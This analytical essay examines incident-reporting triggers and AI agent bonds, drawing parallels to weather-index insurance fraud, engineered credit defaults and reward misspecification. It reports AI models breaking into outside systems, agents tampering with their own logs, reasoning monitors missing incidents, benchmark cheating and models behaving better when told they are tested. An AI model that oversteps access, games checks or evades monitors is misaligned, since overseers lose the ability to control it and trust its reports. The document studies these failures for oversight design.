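| Mythos 5 uploads malicious software | Does not fire: no injury, and no concealment found | Depends on how serious the harm to property was | Fires |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Does not fire, for the same reasons | Depends on the deleted records, and on whether taking the data broke EU privacy law | Fires |
| Research model and early Opus 4.6 enter outside systems | Does not fire, for the same reasons | Depends on what damage they did | Fires |
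| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Depends on "deceptive" and "materially increased" | Depends on how serious the harm was | Fires, if the agents cannot edit the log |
| Coding agent deletes a database | Does not fire | Depends on the loss, and probably on backups | Fires |

The middle column shows only whether each incident meets the definition. The duty to report may not apply even to those that do, because Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market and these incidents involved models in tests.

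The log rule does best because somebody chose it after the incidents, knowing which action it had to catch. It would not have helped in another case described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorized actions online. A rule against outside connections would have fired as soon as the permitted work began. To catch the misbehavior, the institute would have needed a list of the systems the model was allowed to access. Anthropic's own tests also lacked such a list, since none of the four prompts stated which systems were in scope.

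### Finding the incidents

A trigger also needs someone to notice that its condition has been met. The review that preceded Anthropic's original July report found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. One incident consisted of four runs, so there were six bad runs, or about one in 23,500. The monitor in the earlier example, which caught 90% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 0.5% of good ones, would probably have caught five of the six and flagged about 700 good ones.

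That review missed the fourth incident, which took place in January 2026. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting records to share with METR. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so it does not make developers look for incidents. If this incident had been reportable there, the 15 days would have started in August, seven months after it happened.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The flagged records included seven bad runs, fewer than one per million. If every flag had triggered a report, the Office of Emergency Services would have received millions of false alarms.

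The office defends a narrow definition. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report of every security breach at an AI company. That is reasonable, but a law can exclude some breaches without requiring injuries. A report to the state is also short. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

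Suppose a needless report costs a developer $20,000 in staff time (F), and a missed warning costs the public $20 million (M). Both figures are invented. Under the threshold rule, F / (F + M), the developer should report whenever there is more than a 0.1% chance that the event matters. Arnold and Llerena reach a similar conclusion without calculating a threshold. They would apply light reporting duties to a wider range of events, including unexpected behavior and security failures, and require more burdensome disclosures only for the narrow categories.

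The law may move in that direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI, whose leaders opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, has asked the state to toughen SB 53. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026), California's government recommended wider incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would have to pass these recommendations, and agreeing on the wording could take a while. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

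### Thresholds that developers set and read themselves

Developers' own safety policies mostly base their triggers on what a model is able to do instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how these policies set capability thresholds, such as being able to help develop biological weapons or to automate AI research. Developers commit to testing whether a model is approaching a threshold and, if it is, to protecting its weights better and restricting how people can use it. These triggers are meant to fire before any harm occurs, which the statutory definitions mostly fail to do.

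SB 53 gives the policies some legal force. A large developer must publish its policy and comply with it, and a breach can cost up to $1 million. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and then checks the results. But a developer can change its policy if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

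Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had filed a complaint about OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's policy called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in any model with high cybersecurity risk. The group alleged that the model had crossed that threshold and that OpenAI released it without the safeguards, which OpenAI disputed. If the group is right, the model met the policy's trigger but OpenAI did not take the required action. In August, by contrast, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model until stronger security controls were in place, according to Fortune. In both cases, OpenAI measured the capability and decided how to respond.

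Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, meaning AI has sped up AI development. The threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its public share sale that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

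A company's expectation is a poor trigger for a contract. If Anthropic had announced that it expected no speed-up, outsiders would have found that very hard to disprove. The expectation clause is still useful, because waiting for a measured speed-up could mean acting too late. Companies usually have more reason to deny reaching a threshold than to announce it, so Anthropic's announcement is more credible than a denial would have been.

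The other half of the condition is easier to check, and METR had tried. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published five days before the filing, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR found that Anthropic's risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

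METR's estimate has most of what a trigger needs: a measured quantity, a baseline period, and a measurer outside the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but because of the redactions, readers of the published assessment can't repeat the calculation and have to trust METR's judgement.

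For Jamaica's catastrophe bond, the National Hurricane Center measures the storm and a separate firm applies the formula. An AI developer, by contrast, chooses the threshold in its own safety policy, runs the tests, interprets the results and announces whether the threshold has been met. Even outside investigators work within limits that the company sets. Mission Local reports that OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood Research to examining 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities more than a month earlier, and that the two groups agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Anthropic's agreement with METR over its own four incidents is broader and covers employee interviews and records from outside the period of the incidents.

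Two recent California laws create a framework for independent organizations that verify AI systems and a registry of AI auditors. The November recommendations also call for baseline standards set by the state and mandatory outside testing. At an August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

An outside auditor could repeat a planted test more easily than a forecast. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a version of the exercise with no solution inside the permitted area, much as Zhong and colleagues did with impossible programming tasks. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. A policy could set a limit on that rate and have the auditor run the test. But the rate is hard to interpret, because the newer models misbehaved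 only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

### When readers disagree

A definition that needs judgement can still work as a trigger if different readers nearly always reach the same verdict. Readers did not agree about the attack on Hugging Face. The state official found that it fell below SB 53's threshold, while Arnold and Llerena found every element of the deception clause open to dispute. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

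Anthropic judged the same logged actions differently in two reports. In July, it described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet they could see was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief and that their behavior was misaligned. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

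A verdict can depend heavily on what the reader has already seen. In one experiment, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results the original had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognize a real system than the original had been.

Automated monitors also differed when Anthropic tested several on its three main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior, and another set of filters would have blocked two of the three incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning caught two but missed the most serious case, involving Mythos 5, because they relied on the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. This is a good argument for basing triggers on a model's actions and ignoring its explanation.

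If a contract relies on people's verdicts, the parties should measure agreement in a way that accounts for how rare misbehavior is. Suppose two trained reviewers each read the same 1,000 runs and label 20 as misbehavior, but only 10 runs appear on both lists.

| | Second reviewer: misbehavior | Second reviewer: no misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: misbehavior | 10 | 10 |
| First reviewer: no misbehavior | 10 | 970 |

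The reviewers agree on 98% of the runs, but nearly all of that agreement is about runs in which nothing happened. Two people who each picked 20 runs at random to label as misbehavior would agree on about 96%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is about 0.49 here, where 0 means people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. If a supplier forfeited its bond whenever the first reviewer found misbehavior, the second reviewer would reject half of the forfeits.

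## What happens when someone can influence the measurement?

Air pressure makes a good index because nobody with money at stake can change it. Economists call such a quantity exogenous, meaning that forces outside the contract determine it. Under the World Bank's 2026 bond, Jamaica would gain at least $60 million if a storm's pressure fell just below the bond's threshold, and investors would lose the same amount, but neither can change the pressure.

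Farmers can't stop the rain either, but they can put a cake pan over a rain gauge.

### The Colorado rain gauges

The US government subsidizes insurance that pays farmers and ranchers when too little rain falls, whether or not their grass grows. The Colorado Sun (2024) explains that the government divides the land into squares 17 miles across, each with at least four weather stations. The farmer picks two months that matter for the crop and a cutoff, such as 80% of average rainfall, and is paid if rainfall in those months is below the cutoff. A policy that could pay $2,000 might cost $200, and the government covers about half of the cost.

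Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers raised cattle near Springfield, Colorado. Between July 2016 and June 2017, they and their helpers disabled rain gauges to simulate a drought, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, in *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*. Esch plugged gauges with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over the buckets that collected the rain. Jagers covered a gauge with a blade from a farm disc, and his son used a cake pan. Esch's farmhand, Mark Fox, punched holes in gauges with a hammer. AgWeb's *Rain Robbers* counts at least 16 damaged stations in Colorado and Kansas. By one account, the idea came from local talk about a bird that had got into a gauge and lowered its readings.

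The false claims came to about $3.13 million, and the damage to the gauges was $11,000. Other people profited too, as Colorado farmers claimed $8.52 million that year on suspicious readings and only about $3.5 million of it went to a small group in Esch and Jagers' county. Some of the others may not have known about the tampering. When many contracts share an index, one person who tampers with it can trigger all of them.

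The two men admitted only part of what the government accused them of.

| Status | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted in guilty pleas | The conspiracy to tamper with gauges in 2016 and 2017 | $3.1 million in restitution between them, with two months in prison for Esch and six for Jagers |
| Settled without further admission | Civil claims under two federal laws against defrauding the government | $3.5 million between them |
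| Only alleged | Fox's statement that the tampering went back to at least 2010 | Prosecutors looked at other years but ran into legal time limits |

Jagers' son also pleaded guilty and received three years of probation.

Weather service staff had noticed that storms on their radar left no rain in the gauges. They first suspected faulty equipment, even after a crew found cut wires on New Year's Day 2017. Separately, the Department of Agriculture noticed unusually large payouts in the area, and its investigators contacted the weather service early that year. The largest payments still went out in June, and a grand jury did not indict the two men until 2023. Because parametric insurance pays quickly, the money may be gone before anyone establishes that the reading was false.

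### Defaulting on purpose

In a credit default swap, a buyer pays regular premiums to a seller, who pays out if a named company defaults on its debts. The usual trigger is a missed payment of at least $1 million. The company decides whether to make that payment, so a buyer can offer it something in return for missing one.

In 2013, the betting company Codere was trying to restructure about €1 billion of debt. GSO Capital Partners, part of the investment firm Blackstone, had bought swaps that would pay out if Codere failed to pay its debts. According to Kramer Levin's *Nonconventional CDS Credit Events Part 2*, GSO offered Codere a loan, reportedly on condition that it delay an interest payment until the grace period had run out. The industry committee that rules on such contracts found that a failure to pay had occurred (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, *Codere Finance (Luxembourg)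 S.A*, 2013). Codere had met the trigger exactly as written, but it had done so at the request of the firm that would collect on the swaps.

GSO planned a bolder version with the American homebuilder Hovnanian. Solus Alternative Asset Management, an investor that had sold swaps on the company, alleges in its *Complaint* (2018) that GSO offered Hovnanian cheap financing in return for missing an interest payment of $1.04 million, $40,000 above the threshold. Hovnanian owed the payment to its own subsidiary, so no outside lender would lose anything, and according to Solus, Hovnanian had nearly half a billion dollars in cash. Thomson Reuters' *Opportunistic Credit Default Swap Strategies* (2018) points out that the low threshold lets a company trigger its swaps without putting its other debts into default.

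The plan would also have increased the payout. A swap pays more when the company's cheapest bond is worth less, so Hovnanian agreed to issue a 22-year bond with an interest rate low enough that investors would value it far below face value.

A federal court declined to block the deal in January 2018, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CDS Market Integrity After Hovnanian*. The parties settled that May, and Solus agreed to drop its lawsuit (BloombergQuint, 2018). The settlement released Hovnanian from having to miss the payment, so the trigger never fired, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020).

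Better instruments could have corrected the false readings in Colorado, but even a perfectly accurate record would have made no difference with Codere, because it really did miss the payment. Fletcher (2019), in *Engineered Credit Default Swaps*, argues that deals like Codere's probably don't break the laws against market manipulation, because they involve no fraud or misrepresentation. She also shows that swap sellers can influence the outcome too, by helping a company avoid a default or undo one.

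ISDA, the industry body that writes the standard swap contract, changed the definition in 2019 so that a missed payment counts only if it results from, or results in, a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness or financial condition. The change took effect in January 2020, and more than 1,300 firms and funds had signed up to apply it to their existing contracts.

ISDA's proposal (2019) lists signs that a default is artificial. Hovnanian's plan had several, including an arrangement meant to benefit a swap holder, a debt owed only to an affiliate, and enough cash to pay. The guidance accepts some deliberate defaults that help rescue a company heading for bankruptcy. Codere's might still qualify, because the company had been losing money and needed to restructure.

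ISDA concedes that nobody can define every artificial default in advance. It also notes that the committee has to infer the cause of a default because it can't observe the cause directly. A contract that used to need very little adjudication therefore needs more. To limit this, the committee may presume that a default is genuine unless there is evidence to the contrary.

ISDA sees some benefit in the uncertainty. Suppose a swap buyer has to give a company $30 million in cheap financing to stage a default that would pay the buyer $100 million. If the committee is certain to accept the default, the buyer makes $70 million. If the chance of acceptance is below 30%, the buyer loses money on average. Fletcher still considers the proposal too narrow and would extend it to every kind of engineered outcome.

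### Who could game an agent's trigger

An AI agent's trigger can have both problems, because people can alter the log and can also influence the actions it records. In the example of the purchasing agent's bond against unapproved payments above $10,000, the developer trained the model, the supplier operates the agent, and the company that uses it would be the claimant. The table gives an example of each kind of interference by each party that might have a reason to attempt it. Two of the developer's examples concern other triggers, since the developer has no money in this bond.

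| Move | Developer | Operator | Claimant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper with the instrument | | Edits the agent's trace before the auditor sees it | Deletes an approval from the payment log | Enters an approval that nobody gave |
| Stay just under the line | Trains a model with slightly less computing power than a law covers | Sets the agent to pay large invoices in installments of $9,900 | | Splits a $12,000 invoice into two payments |
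| Shift harm to where nothing is measured | Fixes only the behavior that an outside test covers | Moves large purchases to a card that the log leaves out | | Signs a lease that commits the company to pay later |
| Provoke the trigger | | | Tells the agent that a manager has approved a payment by telephone | |
| Withhold the record | Refuses to release the model's reasoning | Fails to hand over the trace | Hides an approval that it has on file | Does the work in a script whose steps no log records |

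The operator doesn't want the trigger to fire and the claimant does, so neither should have sole control of the log. Developers have similar control when they test their own models against their own safety thresholds. The agent has no money at stake, but it can still have a reason to avoid asking for approval if asking would get in the way of finishing its task. OpenAI's agents tampered with their own records during the attack on Hugging Face.

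The company making the claim could profit most by causing the violation itself, much as Hovnanian did. It could tell the agent to pay $10,001 to one of the company's own subsidiaries and not record its approval. The money would stay in the group, and the company would collect $100,000. The contract could exclude payments to subsidiaries, but a friendly outside firm could take the money and return it. The contract could instead exclude any violation that the company caused, but someone would then have to decide what caused it, as ISDA's committee now does.

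Withholding evidence is easier to deal with, because the contract can penalize it. Hua and colleagues' deadline for handing over the trace penalizes a provider that withholds it. The purchasing bond needs a similar rule that the company loses its claim if it can't produce its payment log.

### What one millimeter is worth

How much a small change in the reading is worth depends on how the payout is structured. Suppose an insurance policy pays $10 million if less than 30 millimeters of rain falls in a month. Near that threshold, a one-millimeter change can be worth the full $10 million. If the payout instead rises evenly from zero to $10 million as rainfall drops from 30 millimeters to zero, each millimeter is worth about $0.33 million.

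| Real rainfall | Rain that the tamperer hides | Gain if the policy pays all or nothing | Gain if the payout is graduated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5 mm | 1 mm | $10 million | $0.17 million |
| 20 mm | 1 mm | Nothing | $0.33 million |
| 45 mm | 16 mm | $10 million | $0.33 million |
| 45 mm | 45 mm | $10 million | $10 million |

The graduated policy greatly reduces what a farmer can gain by covering one gauge for an afternoon. To collect the full $10 million, the farmer would have to hide all the rain for a month, and anyone looking at the radar would be more likely to notice that. But someone who can disable every gauge gains just as much as before.

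The advantage also depends on what the tamperer knows. Suppose the month's rainfall is equally likely to be any amount from zero to 60 millimeters, and the farmer must tamper before knowing the total. Hiding one millimeter is then worth about $167,000 on average under either policy. The all-or-nothing policy is more dangerous because a farmer can watch the total and tamper only if the month is ending near the payout threshold. The graduated policy in this example also pays half as much on average. If its maximum payout were doubled to match, early tampering would be worth twice as much as under the all-or-nothing policy.

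The $60 million jump in Jamaica's new bond doesn't create a tampering problem, because nobody can change the air pressure by even a millibar. But the purchasing agent's bond has a $100,000 jump between payments of $10,000 and $10,001, and several parties can influence which amount is paid.

Suppose the supplier instead forfeited one dollar for every dollar of a payment above $10,000, with the forfeit capped at $100,000. The company would then earn $1 from the unapproved payment of $10,001 to a subsidiary, though it would still earn the full $100,000 from a payment of $110,000. Splitting a $12,000 invoice would save the supplier $2,000 instead of $100,000. The contract could remove the remaining incentive to split invoices by treating all payments to the same firm within 30 days as a single payment.

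### Protecting the measurement

Using several instruments makes tampering more work, but having four or more stations in each square did not prevent the Colorado fraud. Most of the stations were remote, and the same simple methods worked on all of them. The way the contract combines readings also matters. If four gauges would each have recorded 40 millimeters and someone covers one, the average falls to 30. The median, which for four gauges is the average of the middle two, stays at 40. Covering a second gauge lowers both to 20, so the median protects against one bad gauge but not two.

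Adding a different kind of instrument is more useful than adding another of the same kind. Radar exposed the Colorado fraud because a cake pan has no effect on it. Similarly, the bank's statement is a check on the purchasing agent because it shows a $12,000 payment whatever the company's log contains. But the statement doesn't show whether a manager approved the payment. The company could send the auditor a copy of each approval as soon as the manager gives it, so that deleting the company's copy later would leave a mismatch with the auditor's.

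A suspected case of tampering with a weather station in Paris shows how useful it is to have someone watching the readings. On April 15, 2026, the temperature recorded at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, after the day had already begun to cool. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket had staked about $1.4 million on that station's high for that day and another with a similar spike, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). One trader made more than $21,000. Ruben Hallali, whose firm monitors the station closely because it certifies parametric insurance at the airport, was among those who reported the readings. The French forecasting office complained to the police, whose investigation was still open in August.

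Polymarket switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, which is also a single point of failure. Its competitor Kalshi arranged for The Weather Company to compare readings with nearby stations and weather models before using them to settle bets, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026). A jump of 5°C in 12 minutes would probably fail that check. A smaller manipulation might pass, and it could be enough to win a bet that depends on a single degree. Screening also lets someone reject a strange reading that is true. A contract should therefore set the screening rule in advance and allow a few days for screening before paying out.

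Random audits are better at catching repeated misbehavior than a single act. Suppose the purchasing agent pays 1,000 invoices in a year and an auditor checks 100 of them at random for signs of splitting. If the agent split 20 invoices, the auditor has about an 88% chance of checking at least one of them. If it split only one, the chance is 10%.

The risk of an audit deters tampering only if the penalty is large enough. If tampering earns an amount G, and anyone caught must return it and pay a further penalty P, tampering loses money on average only when the chance of getting caught exceeds G / (G + P). In Colorado, G was about $3.1 million and the civil settlement added $3.5 million, so that chance needed to exceed about 47%. This calculation leaves out prison, which may well have worried the farmers more than the money. If a company that falsified its log to collect the $100,000 bond had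 to return it and pay another $900,000, the chance would only need to exceed 10%.

The Colorado case also offers some evidence about rewards for informants. US law lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Fox became the official whistleblower in 2020, and his account matched what the farmers later admitted. He died before the settlement, and his estate received about $500,000 of it. But investigators had known about the tampering since 2017, so Fox probably contributed most by helping them prove who was behind it.

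Before Fox went to the government, he used what he knew to extort Esch. He once demanded $21 million, and Esch paid him more than $70,000 in bail and cash to keep quiet. An accomplice can sell either silence or information, so a reward has to compete with what the guilty party will pay. The reward can also go to someone who took part in the fraud, as it did in Colorado.

A bond could set aside part of any forfeited money to reward informants, such as an employee who saw colleagues editing an agent's traces. But this only works if a person knows about the tampering. If the agent starts splitting invoices on its own, there may be nobody to report it.

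## How far is trigger gaming the same problem as reward misspecification?

A purchasing agent that splits a $12,000 invoice to stay below a $10,000 approval limit follows the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose. AI developers face a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Reward misspecification means the function gives high scores to behavior its designer did not want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits such a function.

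*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a well-known case in which OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to circle the targets that earned points and never finished the race. Points were a proxy for racing well, and training reinforced whatever raised them.

### How often models exploit their rewards

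In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's software environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its runs.

Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks in *Every Model Cheats*. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed what the models must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating also shifted to other methods, much as a payment limit can lead to split invoices.

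The best recent models cheat much less than others on some tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

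A model's low cheating rate on one test is weak evidence that it will rarely cheat on another. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where the worst model cheated 13.9% of the time, but it cheated on 84% of one set of coding tasks in *SpecBench* (2026). *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compared models across 21 games and found that a model's hacking rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. A buyer therefore cannot tell from one good score whether a supplier's agent will game a trigger.

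Some benchmarks plant an opportunity to cheat, so that software can detect cheating without anyone judging it afterwards. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this in 89 coding environments. Planted opportunities are verifiable triggers for reward hacking itself, but a model may behave differently if it knows about them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one planted environment, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate only fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, planted tests like those in ImpossibleBench could make a model like Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is in ordinary work.

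### Gaps in contracts and gaps in rewards

A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists have long known that people can't write one, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers can't write a complete reward function either, for largely the same reasons. The table lists their parallels alongside the purchasing agent's bond against unapproved payments.

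| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified | In the purchasing agent's bond |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | The designer overlooks side effects | The wording covers bank transfers but not company cards |
| Drafting is expensive | Engineering is expensive | Nobody lists every way to divide an invoice |
| Courts can't verify some facts | Nobody knows how to teach some goals | The log can't show what the manager would have said |
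| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward | The parties revise the wording at each renewal |
| A court will fill the gaps | A third party will fill the gaps | An auditor decides whether two payments were really one |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable." *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same argument to language models, since nobody can define the best output for every possible input.

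Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs supply terms that the parties left out. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows she could be charged for the damage or lose her job. A robot that earns rewards only for moving boxes would knock it over.

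An automatic trigger is closer to the robot's reward than to the worker's contract. If the bond made the supplier liable for "evading the approval rule," a court could treat two payments of $6,000 as evasion. A trigger that checks only the amount and the approval can't detect that evasion. The parties chose the trigger so that nobody would have to interpret the contract, but they also gave up the implied terms that make incomplete contracts safe to sign.

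### What happens to the things left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved how optimizing an objective can affect the things it omits. In their model, a machine optimizes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another.

If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one. That would improve the score, so the state could not have been final.

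Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can't add up to more than 100, so the best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. Now suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The machine raises those two to about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to zero. The objective rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total the designer cares about falls from 20 to 14.1.

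The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. A second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, for any bad outcome, optimizing an incomplete objective will eventually produce a worse one, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions in which even an objective that covers every attribute can be catastrophic.

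These theorems are about objectives that always reward more of something, which a yes-or-no trigger doesn't do. Once the agent has approval for every large payment, extra approvals gain it nothing, so the trigger itself doesn't push anything to an extreme. But the agent also has a task, such as buying supplies cheaply and quickly, and the trigger only limits how it can do that. If neither the task nor the trigger mentions the reliability of suppliers, reliability can still fall to its minimum.

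Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by revising the objective regularly. In the worst case, where the machine ruins an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the machine never wastes resources, well-chosen revisions can guarantee improvement, as long as the machine doesn't change the world faster than the person can respond. Reviewing the bond's wording once a year would be slow for an agent that makes hundreds of payments a day.

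### Actions that change the index and actions that change the harm

Basis risk depends on how the index and the harm vary together from one event to the next. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that pay people according to a measure that differs from the employer's goal. The quality of the incentive depends instead on whether the actions that improve the measure also advance the goal.

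| Action | Chance that the bond's trigger fires | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Getting approval for a $12,000 payment | Falls | Falls |
| Splitting the payment in two | Falls | No change |
| Paying from an account that the log leaves out | Falls | No change, or a rise |
| Checking a supplier's finances before paying a deposit | No change | Falls |

A trigger can have low basis risk and still give poor incentives. Suppose a company's records show that unapproved payments and purchasing losses have always risen and fallen together, because both are common in busy months. An insurer would consider unapproved payments a good index of the losses. But once money depends on the index, splitting invoices will improve it without reducing the losses.

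A simplified version of Baker's model measures the damage. Let p be the effect of a unit of effort on the index and v its effect on the goal, and let the cost of effort rise with its square. The best contract based on the index then achieves this share of what a contract based on the goal itself could achieve:

(average of v × p)² / (average of v² × average of p²)

Suppose three situations arise equally often, and effort improves the index by one unit in each. In one, the effort goes into getting approvals, which reduces harm by one unit. In the other two, it goes into splitting payments or moving them outside the log, which doesn't reduce harm. The formula gives one third. The best contract also rewards a unit of improvement in the index at only a third of the value of a unit of prevented harm, because a stronger incentive would mostly encourage more splitting and off-log payments.

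Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a similar lesson from research on jobs with several tasks. A school that pays teachers for high test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better even though test scores are easy to measure. Likewise, a very large penalty for missing approvals could lead a supplier to focus on approvals and neglect choosing whom to buy from.

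### Whether a trigger can be impossible to game

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to optimize a proxy, a measure that stands in for the true goal. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy (a complete way of behaving) above another while the true goal ranks them the other way round, and unhackable if no such pair exists. Their definition also covers tampering with the measurement, as in the rain-gauge fraud.

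They illustrate it with a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both other rooms. In this example, a proxy can safely omit rooms only if together they matter no more than any one room it includes. The purchasing agent's bond would fail that test if all the misbehavior it omits could together do more harm than one unapproved payment.

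The result is much stricter if the agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions. An unhackable proxy must then either rank all policies exactly as the true goal does or rank them all equally. A trigger that never fires is unhackable because it ranks all policies equally, but it can't detect misbehavior.

A yes-or-no trigger can fail even if it measures the harm perfectly. Suppose a trigger fires in any month when an agent causes more than $10,000 of harm.

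| Policy | Average harm per month | Chance that the trigger fires in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cause $9,900 of harm every month | $9,900 | 0% |
| Cause no harm in nine months out of ten, and $11,000 in the other | $1,100 | 10% |

The first policy does nine times as much harm as the second and never sets off the trigger. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example, in which a proxy that changes in a single jump stands in for a goal that changes smoothly. A penalty proportional to the harm would rank the two policies correctly, which is another reason to use graduated consequences.

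The theorem is less discouraging when the agent has only a fixed list of policies and can't mix them at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy then always exists, apart from a trivial exception. A company can get closer to this case by allowing the agent only certain sequences of actions. But an unhackable proxy can still give equal scores to policies that differ in true reward, so a trigger could meet the definition and still fail to distinguish honest work from some kinds of misbehavior.

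Skalse and colleagues also warn that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only problem is that it gives a low score to an excellent policy that training would be unlikely to find. A trigger can therefore be hackable in this sense even if nobody is likely to game it.

### When optimization breaks the correlation

Designers usually choose a proxy because it has tracked the goal well in the past. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this into its definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true goal under a base policy, such as ordinary human behavior, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces worse results, judged by the true goal, than the base policy did.

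One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But a system trained to raise average speed learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the highway moving freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so training had pushed the system outside the distribution of the original data, which gave no evidence that the proxy would fail there.

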